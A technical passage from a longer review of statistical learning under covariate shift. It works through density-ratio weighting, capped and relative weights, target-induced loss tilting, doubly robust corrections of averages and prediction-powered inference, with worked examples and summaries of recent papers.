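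With the helpful shift (s = 4, t = 0.25), the same weights raise the floor from 0.00015 to 0.020. Here the source inputs vary more than the target inputs, which protects the coefficient from shrinkage. Weighting removes that protection.

Both results occur because weighting changes the effective penalty. Weighted ridge with penalty λ has the same noise-free coefficient as unweighted ridge with penalty λs/t, so weighting divides the effective penalty by 16 under the harmful shift and multiplies it by 16 under the helpful one.

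The overall scale of the weights matters for the same reason. Multiplying every weight by 100 has the same effect on a ridge fit as dividing λ by 100. If a closed program accepts example weights and does not rescale them, the analyst can remove the floor by scaling all the weights by a suitable factor that grows with n. This is a form of tuning, and it works even if all the weights are equal.

### Large weights and wrong weights

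A few examples with very large weights can dominate the fit. If the labels have noise variance σ², the weighted average of the noise in n examples has variance σ²V²/n, where V² is the mean square of the density ratio over source inputs. Averaging n weighted examples therefore reduces noise only as much as averaging n/V² unweighted ones. If source and target are normal with variance 1 and their means are a distance d apart, V² is exp(d²), which is about 2.7 at d = 1, 55 at d = 2 and 8,100 at d = 3.

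The analyst also has to estimate the ratio. One method is to train a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier predicts that an input came from the target with probability P, the estimated ratio is P/(1 − P). A probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, and 0.975 gives 39, so a small error in the probability can double the weight.

Errors in the weights can create a separate error floor. Suppose the analyst in the straight-line example estimates the weights as 1.8 on [1, 2] and 0.2 on [0, 1], instead of 2 and 0. The fitted line then approaches the best line for a population with a tenth of its inputs below 1. That line's target error is 0.039, about seven times the error with correct weights. More labels do not help unless the estimated weights also improve.

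Improving the estimated weights can take a lot of unlabelled data. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove nearly optimal rates for kernel methods with estimated weights, even when the true ratio is unbounded. Their guarantee holds at every level of smoothness of f* they consider only if the number of unlabelled inputs from each population grows faster than n. For the roughest ratios they allow, it must grow as n², which is 100 million inputs for 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. For smoother ratios it may grow as n^1.5, which is a million inputs.

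### Capped and relative weights

The simplest way to control large weights is to cap them at some level τ. Another is to use the relative density ratio,

q(x)/((1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)),

which compares the target with a mixture of source and target. It never exceeds 1/α, however rare the input is in the source.

Both bring back some of the bias that weighting was meant to remove. In the diagnosis example (5% of source patients, 60% of target patients and a true effect of 9 points), the density ratio for a diagnosed patient is 12. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 and unlimited source data, the choice of weights has this effect:

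| Weights | Weight on a diagnosed patient | Predicted effect (true value 9) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.0 | 21.6 |
| Density ratio capped at 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Full density ratio | 12 | 7.7 | 0.99 |

The penalty and the cap both contribute to the error in this example, and *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) identifies the same two sources of bias in weighted kernel ridge regression. Without the penalty, the cap would cause no error, because the model can represent the true function and any positive weight on the diagnosed patients would recover the 9 points.

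A cap can rise with the sample size n so that its bias disappears. Ma and colleagues set the cap τ at √(nV²). At most a share V²/τ of target inputs can have a ratio above it. With V² = 4 and n = 10,000, the cap is 200 and affects no more than 2% of target inputs. Their guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the true ratio.

Liu and colleagues first estimate the relative ratio because it is bounded and therefore easier to learn. They then cap the estimate and convert it back to an ordinary density ratio. The cap rises with the amount of unlabelled data. They point out that the penalty in the ratio estimate, the cap and the conversion all add bias, and they leave removing it to future work.

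### Target-induced loss tilting

Target-induced loss tilting (TILT), which Yamamoto and Wainwright introduced in May 2026, weights the source errors without estimating a density ratio. It fits two functions together, a predictor f and an auxiliary function b, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) + b(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (κ/m) Σⱼ b(x̃ⱼ)².

The first sum runs over the n labelled source examples and the second over the m unlabelled target inputs. The analyst then discards b and uses f alone. (Yamamoto and Wainwright write λ for the tuning weight κ, but λ is the ridge penalty here.)

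The penalty for using the function b to absorb errors is larger where target inputs are more common, so f has to be accurate mainly at those inputs.

To see which errors count, write h = f − f* for the error of f. With unlimited data, an input x contributes

p(h + b)² + κqb²

to the objective, apart from label noise. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best auxiliary function,

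b = −hp/(p + κq).

Substituting this back leaves κpqh²/(p + κq). Dividing by κ and integrating over all inputs gives the error that f minimises:

weighted error = E[ p(X)/(p(X) + κq(X)) × (f(X) − f*(X))² ], with X drawn from the target.

This is equivalent to weighting each source example by r/(1 + κr), which never exceeds 1/κ. Up to a constant, this weight is the relative density ratio with α = κ/(1 + κ). As κ goes to zero, the weighted error approaches the target error if the source covers the target. As κ grows, b shrinks to zero and f approaches the ordinary source fit.

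In the straight-line example, the implied weight is zero on [0, 1] and constant on [1, 2], so if b is flexible enough, f approaches the best target line for any positive κ. TILT needs the auxiliary function b to represent functions that f can't. If b were also a straight line, moving it into f would leave their sum unchanged and remove the penalty, so the best b would be zero and f would be the ordinary source line.

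### What the TILT bound guarantees

For bounded functions and any ε between 0 and 1, the finite-sample theorem of Yamamoto and Wainwright states that the expected weighted error of f is at most

(1 + ε)A + (C/ε)(M² + σ²)(Hₙ/(κn) + Hₘ/m),

plus a remainder that the analysis can make small. M bounds the size of the functions, and C is a constant. Hₙ measures the complexity of the sums f + b on the source inputs, and Hₘ measures the complexity of b on the target inputs. A smaller κ brings the weighted error closer to the target error but increases the source term.

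A is the error that remains with unlimited data. If b is flexible enough to match its ideal form, A is the smallest weighted error of any allowed f. Otherwise, the mismatch in b adds to A at most (1 + κ)/κ times its mean square, which is 11 times when κ is 0.1. The bound therefore falls to zero only if f's class contains f* or grows until it can approximate f*. A corollary for neural networks gives explicit rates, but it lets both networks grow with the data, so it does not cover a student of fixed size.

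The theorem also assumes that f has no ridge penalty. With a fixed penalty on f, the error floor remains under TILT and is usually higher than for the ordinary source fit, because b learns part of the signal that f should learn. In the diagnosis example with λ = 0.1, κ = 0.1 and an unrestricted b, f predicts 1.9 points for a diagnosed patient, compared with 3 for the ordinary fit, and the target error rises from 21.6 to 30. Multiplying the ridge penalty by κ would raise the prediction to 6.6 points, about the same as with relative weights.

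TILT also does not solve the problem of missing source inputs. Where p is zero, the best b stays bounded only because b and the weight on the error of f are both zero. In the earlier example where the truth turns downwards just beyond the source range, a predictor that keeps rising has a target error of 2/3 but a weighted error of zero.

When the density ratio is at most B, the target error is at most (1 + κB) times the weighted error. For B = 12, that factor is 13 at κ = 1 and 2.2 at κ = 0.1.

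### How TILT performed in regression

Yamamoto and Wainwright first tested TILT with a cubic polynomial as f, a flexible kernel fit as b, and a true function with a local ripple that a cubic can't fit. They kept the target distribution at Beta(2, 5) and moved the source distribution from there towards Beta(5, 2) in 21 steps. Each of 100 trials used 320 source examples and 320 target inputs. At the largest shift, 11% of target inputs fall below 0.1, but only about one source input in 18,000 does.

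TILT had a lower target error than exact density-ratio weights and exact relative weights throughout the sweep, even though it was the only method not given the true densities. Relative weights had a lower target error than the full density ratio in the second half of the sweep. When the shift was large, TILT worked best with intermediate values of κ.

A harder test used 4,096 inputs, with a small network of 16 hidden units as f and a network with three layers of 256 units as b. Source and target were normal distributions with means up to 3 apart, so V² reached about 8,100, and there were only 1,024 labelled source examples. Exact density-ratio weights deteriorated rapidly, as expected, and TILT was the most stable method. However, the analyst needed 128 labelled target examples to choose the settings. TILT also had 36 possible combinations of settings, compared with 12 for relative weights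 and 3 for density-ratio weights, which may explain some of its advantage.

The gain was small when f was flexible enough. In a 16-input problem with 4,096 source examples, ordinary source training and estimated relative weights did about as well as TILT over much of the range. In another test, the density ratio stayed between 0.13 and 7.8, and f had either 20 features, which made it nearly correct, or 8, which made it too simple. A flexible b helped the 8-feature f but could make the 20-feature f worse when κ was very small.

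### How TILT performed on CIFAR-100

The image experiment trained students on clean photographs from CIFAR-100 and tested them on darker, blurrier versions with more contrast and less colour. The teacher network had about 280,000 parameters and the student had about 14,000. One version of TILT, KD-TILT, combined the true labels with the teacher's probabilities on source images. Another, KL-TILT, used only the teacher's probabilities. Both used an auxiliary network as large as the teacher and penalised its effect on the target images.

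Yamamoto and Wainwright compared these students with source-only training and ordinary distillation at six shift strengths from 0 to 1.66, with ten runs each. Without a shift, KL-TILT had a slightly higher loss than the two baselines, and KD-TILT had about the same loss as they did. From moderate shifts onwards, both students had much lower losses and higher accuracy than the baselines.

The benefit depended on the type of corruption. In separate tests with three runs each, KL-TILT overtook ordinary distillation under strong Gaussian or defocus blur. With contrast changes it did so only at a severity of about 1.5, and with pixelation the two methods hardly differed.

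These results are promising for small students, but the theory may not explain them. Clean photographs probably almost never look like the darkened and blurred ones, so the implied weight on most target images would be close to zero. The gains may instead come from how the networks extrapolate. The experiment used labelled target images to choose κ at each shift strength. It also did not vary the number of source labels, so it did not test for an error floor.

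### Selecting source examples

Selecting source examples amounts to giving each one a weight of zero or one. The weights in the straight-line example are of this kind, apart from a constant factor. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) prove in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that selection can remove a target error that remains after training on all the source data, even when every source label is correct. This nearly shows that selection removes the floor, but the theorem relies on special assumptions.

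The analyst needs at least four labelled target examples. For some fraction α below one half, the method considers every subset of αn of the n source examples, fits a model to each, and keeps the model with the lowest loss on the labelled target examples. With n = 100 and α = 0.25, there are about 2 × 10²³ subsets, so the method is a theoretical ideal rather than a practical algorithm.

The model has two useful inputs and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones. Together, the irrelevant inputs act like a ridge penalty. The theorem sets the strength of this penalty so that it stays at α on the averaged scale for the full source sample. With α = 0.25, training on all the data recovers only 80% of each coefficient at any large n, which is the usual floor of a fixed penalty.

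Selecting source examples can move the error from one coefficient to the other, but it can't restore both. The two useful inputs are independent in the source. Keeping only examples in which they have the same sign makes them correlated, and for the true coefficients in the theorem, ridge regression then gets the first coefficient exactly right and the second one wrong by half. The theorem also has the target variance of the second input shrink as 1/n, so the error in its coefficient matters less as n grows. The target error goes to zero, while training on all the data leaves an error of about 0.0037 when α is 0.25.

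The result does not hold for a fixed target. Driss and colleagues prove that if both inputs keep a variance of 1 in the target, no selection of the source data gives a lower error in the limit than the full source data, whose error is 0.04 at α = 0.25. More generally, an inequality in their proof implies that a positive error floor remains for any fixed target in which both inputs vary and neither determines the other.

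Their practical method adjusts continuous weights by gradient descent to reduce the loss on labelled target data. They tested it on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The source was 155,577 comparisons by ordinary users, and the target was questions in science, mathematics and coding. With 6,796 labelled target comparisons to guide the weights, the test loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557, where guessing would give 0.693.

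Hard selection did worse than learned weights in a separate comparison on the same data. The learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, while the best of three selection methods gave 0.619 when it discarded only a tenth of the examples. When these methods kept only the top-scoring tenth, their losses rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. The target labels came from a different annotation process than the source labels, so the learned weights may have corrected differences in labelling as well as covariate shift.

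## How are plug-in estimates of averages corrected?

Weights can also correct an estimate of a single number, such as the average outcome in the target, without retraining the teacher. The plug-in estimate averages the teacher's predictions over the target inputs, so it includes the teacher's average error on those inputs.

In an example using the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift (s = 0.25, t = 4) and a teacher penalty of 0.1, the inputs average 0 in the source and 1.5 in the target. The true coefficient is 1, so the average outcome in the target is 1.5. The noise-free teacher has a coefficient of 0.714, so its predictions in the target average 1.07. The plug-in estimate is therefore 0.43 too low, however many source labels the analyst adds.

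### Adding back the weighted residuals

At an input x, the source residuals (labels minus predictions) average f*(x) − f(x), which is what the teacher's prediction lacks there. Weighting them by the density ratio r gives their average over the target, so the analyst can add that average back:

corrected estimate = (1/m) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first sum is over the m target inputs, the second is over the n source examples, and w is the analyst's estimate of r. This is called the one-step correction. In the example, the residuals average 0.286x, and their weighted mean is 0.286 × 1.5 = 0.43, which equals the missing amount.

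If w is wrong, the expected correction is the source average of w(f* − f), while the correction needed is the source average of r(f* − f). Subtracting one from the other gives the remaining bias:

bias = E[(w(X) − r(X))(f*(X) − f(X))], with X drawn from the source.

The bias is the average product of the error in the weights and the error in the predictions. The table applies this formula to the example.

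| Weights | Expected estimate (true value 1.5) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.07 | −0.43 |
| Correct density ratio | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10% too small everywhere | 1.46 | −0.043 |
| Equal weights | 1.07 | −0.43 |
| Three times too large | 2.36 | +0.86 |

An estimate of this kind is "doubly robust", meaning that it has no bias if either the weights or the predictions are correct, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. When both are wrong, the correction may not improve the estimate. Weights more than twice their correct size make it worse than no correction. Equal weights leave it unchanged, because the teacher's residuals average to zero over the source even though its predictions are badly wrong on the target.

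Correcting the average does not correct the individual predictions. Adding 0.43 to every prediction would lower the target error only from 0.327 to 0.143, because the teacher's error varies with x. The correction also assumes covariate shift, so, like RaT, it would leave the readmission estimate at 30% when home visits have lowered the target risk to 20%.

The residuals should come from examples that the teacher did not see in training. A teacher that memorises its training labels has residuals of zero on them, so the correction would be zero too. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the source data into five or ten parts and computing the residuals in each part with a teacher trained on the others.

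### Learning the weights automatically

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, estimate the weights without estimating either density. They choose the function w that minimises

(source average of w²) − 2 × (target average of w) + a penalty.

The target average of w equals the source average of rw. Apart from the penalty and a constant, the objective is therefore the source average of (w − r)², which is smallest at w = r. The method is automatic in that the analyst can switch to another quantity, such as the average treatment effect in the target, by putting its formula in the middle term.

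In the one-coefficient model, the analyst can restrict w to multiples of x, w(x) = ρx. The unpenalised objective is then 0.25ρ² − 3ρ, which is smallest at ρ = 6. The weights 6x do not resemble a density ratio, since they are negative for negative inputs. But they exactly correct any error proportional to x, because the source average of 6x × x is 1.5, which equals the target average of x.

These weights can also be much more stable than the density ratio. If source and target inputs are both normal, the density ratio in this example has an infinite mean square, because the target variance of 1.75 is more than twice the source variance of 0.25. The weights 6x have a mean square of 9. Unlike the density ratio, however, they protect only against errors that are proportional to x.

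Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which gives valid confidence intervals. Their result requires that, as the two samples grow together, the teacher's error and the error in the weights both go to zero and the product of the two errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). Errors that each fall as n^(−0.3) meet these conditions. At n = 10,000, each error is about 0.063 and their product is 0.004, while n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

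A teacher with a fixed penalty fails the condition because its error does not go to zero. The corrected average can still approach the truth, but its bias shrinks only as fast as the error in the weights. If that error falls as n^(−1/4), ten thousand times as much data reduces the bias by a factor of 10 and the usual standard error by a factor of 100, so the confidence interval becomes less reliable even as the estimate improves.

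In simulations, Chernozhukov and colleagues used a neural network as the teacher and stopped its training after 2, 10, 100 or 500 passes through the data. With 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target inputs, the correction reduced the average bias and the root mean square error at every training length. The reductions were largest after 2 passes, when the network was most biased. They did not vary the sample size, so the experiment shows that the correction helps when the teacher is biased, but not whether the error reaches a floor as the sample grows.

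They estimate how minimum wages above the federal level affected teenage employment in US counties. Counties without the higher minimum wage are the source, and counties with it are the target. For 2007, the estimated effect on the logarithm of employment was −0.131 without control variables and between −0.060 and −0.068 with any of nine methods that used them. The estimates were almost the same whether the weights came from the automatic method or from an explicit formula.

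### When the correction amounts to a smaller penalty

Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023) show in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* that some of these corrections are equivalent to ordinary regressions. Balancing weights are chosen to make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs on average, and "augmented" means that the analyst combines them with a teacher. If the teacher and the weights are both linear in the same features, the corrected estimate equals the average prediction of one linear model. Its coefficients combine the teacher's coefficients with those of ordinary least squares.

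If both parts use ridge penalties, λ for the teacher and δ for the weights, the single model is a ridge regression too. In a direction with source second moment s, its penalty is

δλ/(s + λ + δ),

which is always smaller than λ. With λ = δ = 0.1, this is 0.022 in the example. The coefficient rises from 0.714 to 0.918 and the bias of the average shrinks from 0.43 to 0.12. RaT reaches the same coefficient after two rounds, because using ridge weights is equivalent to fitting a ridge regression to the teacher's residuals and adding the result.

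So when both penalties are fixed, the correction lowers the floor but does not remove it. In this example, a bias of 0.12 remains at any sample size. To remove the floor, either the penalty on the weights or the teacher's penalty has to shrink as n grows.

The equivalence also explains why the correction is useful even after the analyst has tuned the teacher. A penalty of n^(−1/2) is small enough for the one-coefficient model's target error to fall at the best rate, 1/n. At n = 10,000 this penalty is 0.01, and with unlimited target inputs the plug-in average is too low by 0.058, twice its standard error of 0.029. A 95% confidence interval of the right width would contain the true average only about half the time. Adding the correction with δ = 0.01 reduces the bias to 0.002 and raises the standard error only to 0.030.

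A single ridge fit with a penalty of 0.00037 gives exactly the same estimate, so the correction is equivalent to undersmoothing here.

The analyst still has to choose δ. At δ = 0, the corrected estimate is the ordinary least-squares estimate, regardless of the teacher. Bruns-Smith and colleagues found that cross-validation of the weights can select δ = 0, including in a well-known data set on job training, and that least squares can be far from the best choice. They recommend setting δ equal to λ, based on theory and simulations of 36 problems. Their equivalence covers kernel ridge regression but not general neural networks, for which the correction may not match any single refit.

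### Bias or understated uncertainty?

Corrected intervals can perform far better than plug-in intervals even when the plug-in estimate has almost no bias. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, estimate how well a model trained on cheap surrogate labels, such as those produced by a language model, predicts the real outcome in an unlabelled target population. Real outcomes come from a small source sample and surrogate labels from a larger one, and both samples may differ from the target.

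Their method adds two corrections to the plug-in estimate. One is the weighted average of outcome residuals described above. The other uses surrogate labels for cases whose scores are near the decision threshold, where a tiny error in the score can change the classification.

The main comparison used 500 simulations of each of two populations, with 4,000 real outcomes, 16,000 surrogate labels and 80,000 target inputs. Across three measures of accuracy, plug-in 95% intervals contained the true value in 10% to 30% of runs, and corrected intervals in 93% to 96%. The table shows the cases with the lowest and highest plug-in coverage. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and the true-positive rate is the share of positive cases above the threshold. Bias, spread and standard error are in percentage points.

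| Measure | Method | Bias | Actual spread of estimates | Average reported standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, population A | Plug-in | −0.08 | 0.8 | below 0.1 | 10% |
| AUC, population A | Corrected | +0.06 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 93% |
| True-positive rate, population B | Plug-in | +0.28 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 30% |
| True-positive rate, population B | Corrected | −0.12 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 94% |

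Nearly all of the low coverage came from understated uncertainty. The reported standard errors were less than a fifth of the estimates' actual spread because they left out most of the uncertainty in the fitted models. The largest bias, 0.28 points, was less than a quarter of that spread, and with correct standard errors it would lower coverage only from 95% to about 94%. In both cases shown, the plug-in estimates were closer to the truth on average than the corrected ones, which had more variance.

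The models in this comparison had the correct form, so they had no lasting bias to correct. When Shi and colleagues used boosted trees instead, the corrected intervals did much worse, containing the truth in only 29% to 62% of runs at a low threshold and in 76% to 92% for the other measures. The trees' errors were probably still too large for their product with the weight errors to be negligible.

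In their two real data sets, the correction brought the AUC estimate closer to the value computed from target labels revealed afterwards for incomes, but moved it further away for chatbot preferences. In census records of Californians' incomes, with 447 real labels and 552 surrogate labels from a language model, the plug-in AUC was 0.707, the corrected one 0.866 and the revealed one 0.855. For people's preferences between chatbot answers, the plug-in AUC was 0.796, the corrected one 0.848 and the revealed one 0.810. The comparison is rough because the revealed AUC is for the fitted model, while the estimates are for the model that unlimited surrogate labels would produce.

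### A small labelled sample from the target

The analyst does not need weights if they can label a random sample of the target. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the teacher's predictions over many unlabelled target inputs and adds the unweighted average of the residuals in the labelled target sample. The estimate is unbiased if the teacher is independent of that sample, however poor the teacher's predictions are.

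In the one-coefficient example, suppose the analyst has unlimited unlabelled inputs and labels 100 target cases, with a noise variance of 1. The average of the 100 labels alone has a standard error of 0.166. Prediction-powered inference reduces this to 0.107, which would take about 240 labels without the teacher's predictions. The biased teacher still helps because its predictions explain much of the variation between cases, and the residuals correct its average error of 0.43. The residuals would also correct the readmission estimate, because target labels reflect the effect of home visits.

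The gain from prediction-powered inference depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (Zhang, Ye and Li, 2026) proves that there is no gain when a linear teacher is used to estimate linear regression coefficients. In the one-coefficient model, the estimate is the teacher's coefficient c plus a correction from the residuals, which equals the least-squares coefficient minus c. The c cancels, leaving ordinary least squares on the labelled target sample.

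Zhang and colleagues propose a method that uses the teacher to label additional inputs, then reduces the teacher's influence if its labels disagree too much with the real ones. Their intervals remain valid when the unlabelled inputs have a different distribution from the labelled ones. However, the coefficients they estimate describe the labelled population, so this result does not show that source labels can replace target labels.

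An analyst with labels from both the source and target populations can combine them. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, derive estimates of target averages with the lowest possible variance in large samples, under covariate shift and several other assumptions. They also test the assumption by comparing the combined estimate with the target-only average. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the relationship between inputs and labels is probably different in the source population.

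When source and target have the same input distribution but different label relationships, Qiu and colleagues' estimate stays valid even if the fitted prediction function is wrong. They also prove that no estimate can be this robust under covariate shift with the usual ways of setting up the problem, so either the weights or the predictions have to be right.

### Training a student with the correction

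The same idea can correct a student's training loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, start from ordinary self-training, which pools real labels and pseudo-labels. When the student is a single average, pooling 100 real labels with 9,900 pseudo-labels reduces a teacher bias of 0.43 only to 0.424. Their loss instead has three parts:

(average loss on pseudo-labels, all inputs) − (average loss on pseudo-labels, labelled inputs) + (average loss on real labels).

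The last two parts estimate how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss. For an average, minimising this loss gives the prediction-powered estimate. For other models, Zhu and colleagues prove that the slope of the loss at the best parameters goes to zero as both samples grow, even if the teacher is bad. If the loss is also strongly convex, the student converges to those parameters.

This version assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same distribution. A weighted version allows for covariate shift by multiplying the last two parts by the density ratio, although Zhu and colleagues print the inverse of the ratio. They prove that the weighted version's expected value equals the true target loss if either the weights or the teacher's expected losses are correct. In the one-coefficient model, even with weights that are 10% too small, the weighted version would raise the student's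 coefficient from 0.714 to 0.971 and cut the target error from 0.327 to 0.0033.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the weighted version and left practical algorithms for it to future work. Even without a shift, minimising the unweighted loss directly was unstable, so they phased in the correction during training. On photographs from 100 classes, the phased-in correction raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over ordinary self-training when 20% of the images had labels. On a driving data set, it improved results with one sixteenth of the labels but made them slightly worse with a quarter.

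### Learning the correction as a function

With enough target labels, the analyst can estimate the teacher's error at every input. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (Zhou, 2026) studies a teacher that the analyst can query but not refit. The method trains a model on the teacher's residuals in half of the labelled target data, then uses the other half to decide whether to add this model's predictions to the teacher's or use the teacher alone.

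Let δ² now be an upper limit on the teacher's target error, and suppose that the error is a smooth function of d inputs, with smoothness β. Zhou proves that the best worst-case target error is, up to a constant,

min(δ², n^(−2β/(2β+d))),

where n counts labelled target examples. The proposed method achieves this apart from an extra term of order 1/n. The first quantity is the floor from trusting the teacher alone, and the second is the error from learning the correction. For a teacher with a target error of 0.01 and β = 1, learning the correction pays off after about 1,000 labels with one input, ignoring constants. With 20 inputs, it would take about 10²² labels.

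In Zhou's simulations with one input variable, 50 labels and a teacher error of 0.64, the corrected model had an error of 0.013, compared with 0.033 for a model trained from scratch. With 20 input variables and 100 labels, however, the correction raised the error from 0.99 to 1.03, and choosing between the corrected and uncorrected models on held-out data gave an error of 1.01. The theory places no condition on the population that produced the teacher, but the labelled inputs must come from the target population, so it does not cover a shift between labelled and target inputs.

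Su, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, consider pseudo-labels that carry information beyond the inputs, such as a risk score from a system that has also read the doctor's notes. They use the labelled sample to learn the average true outcome for each combination of input and pseudo-label, replace the pseudo-labels with these calibrated values, and train a student on the inputs alone.

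Su and colleagues prove that this student can beat the minimax rate for methods that lack the additional pseudo-labels, even if those methods have all the additional inputs. A teacher that uses only the student's inputs provides no information of this kind. The guarantee requires the calibration function to be sufficiently smooth compared with f* and the pseudo-labelled sample to grow much faster than the labelled one. It also requires both samples to come from the same population, so it does not allow covariate shift between them.
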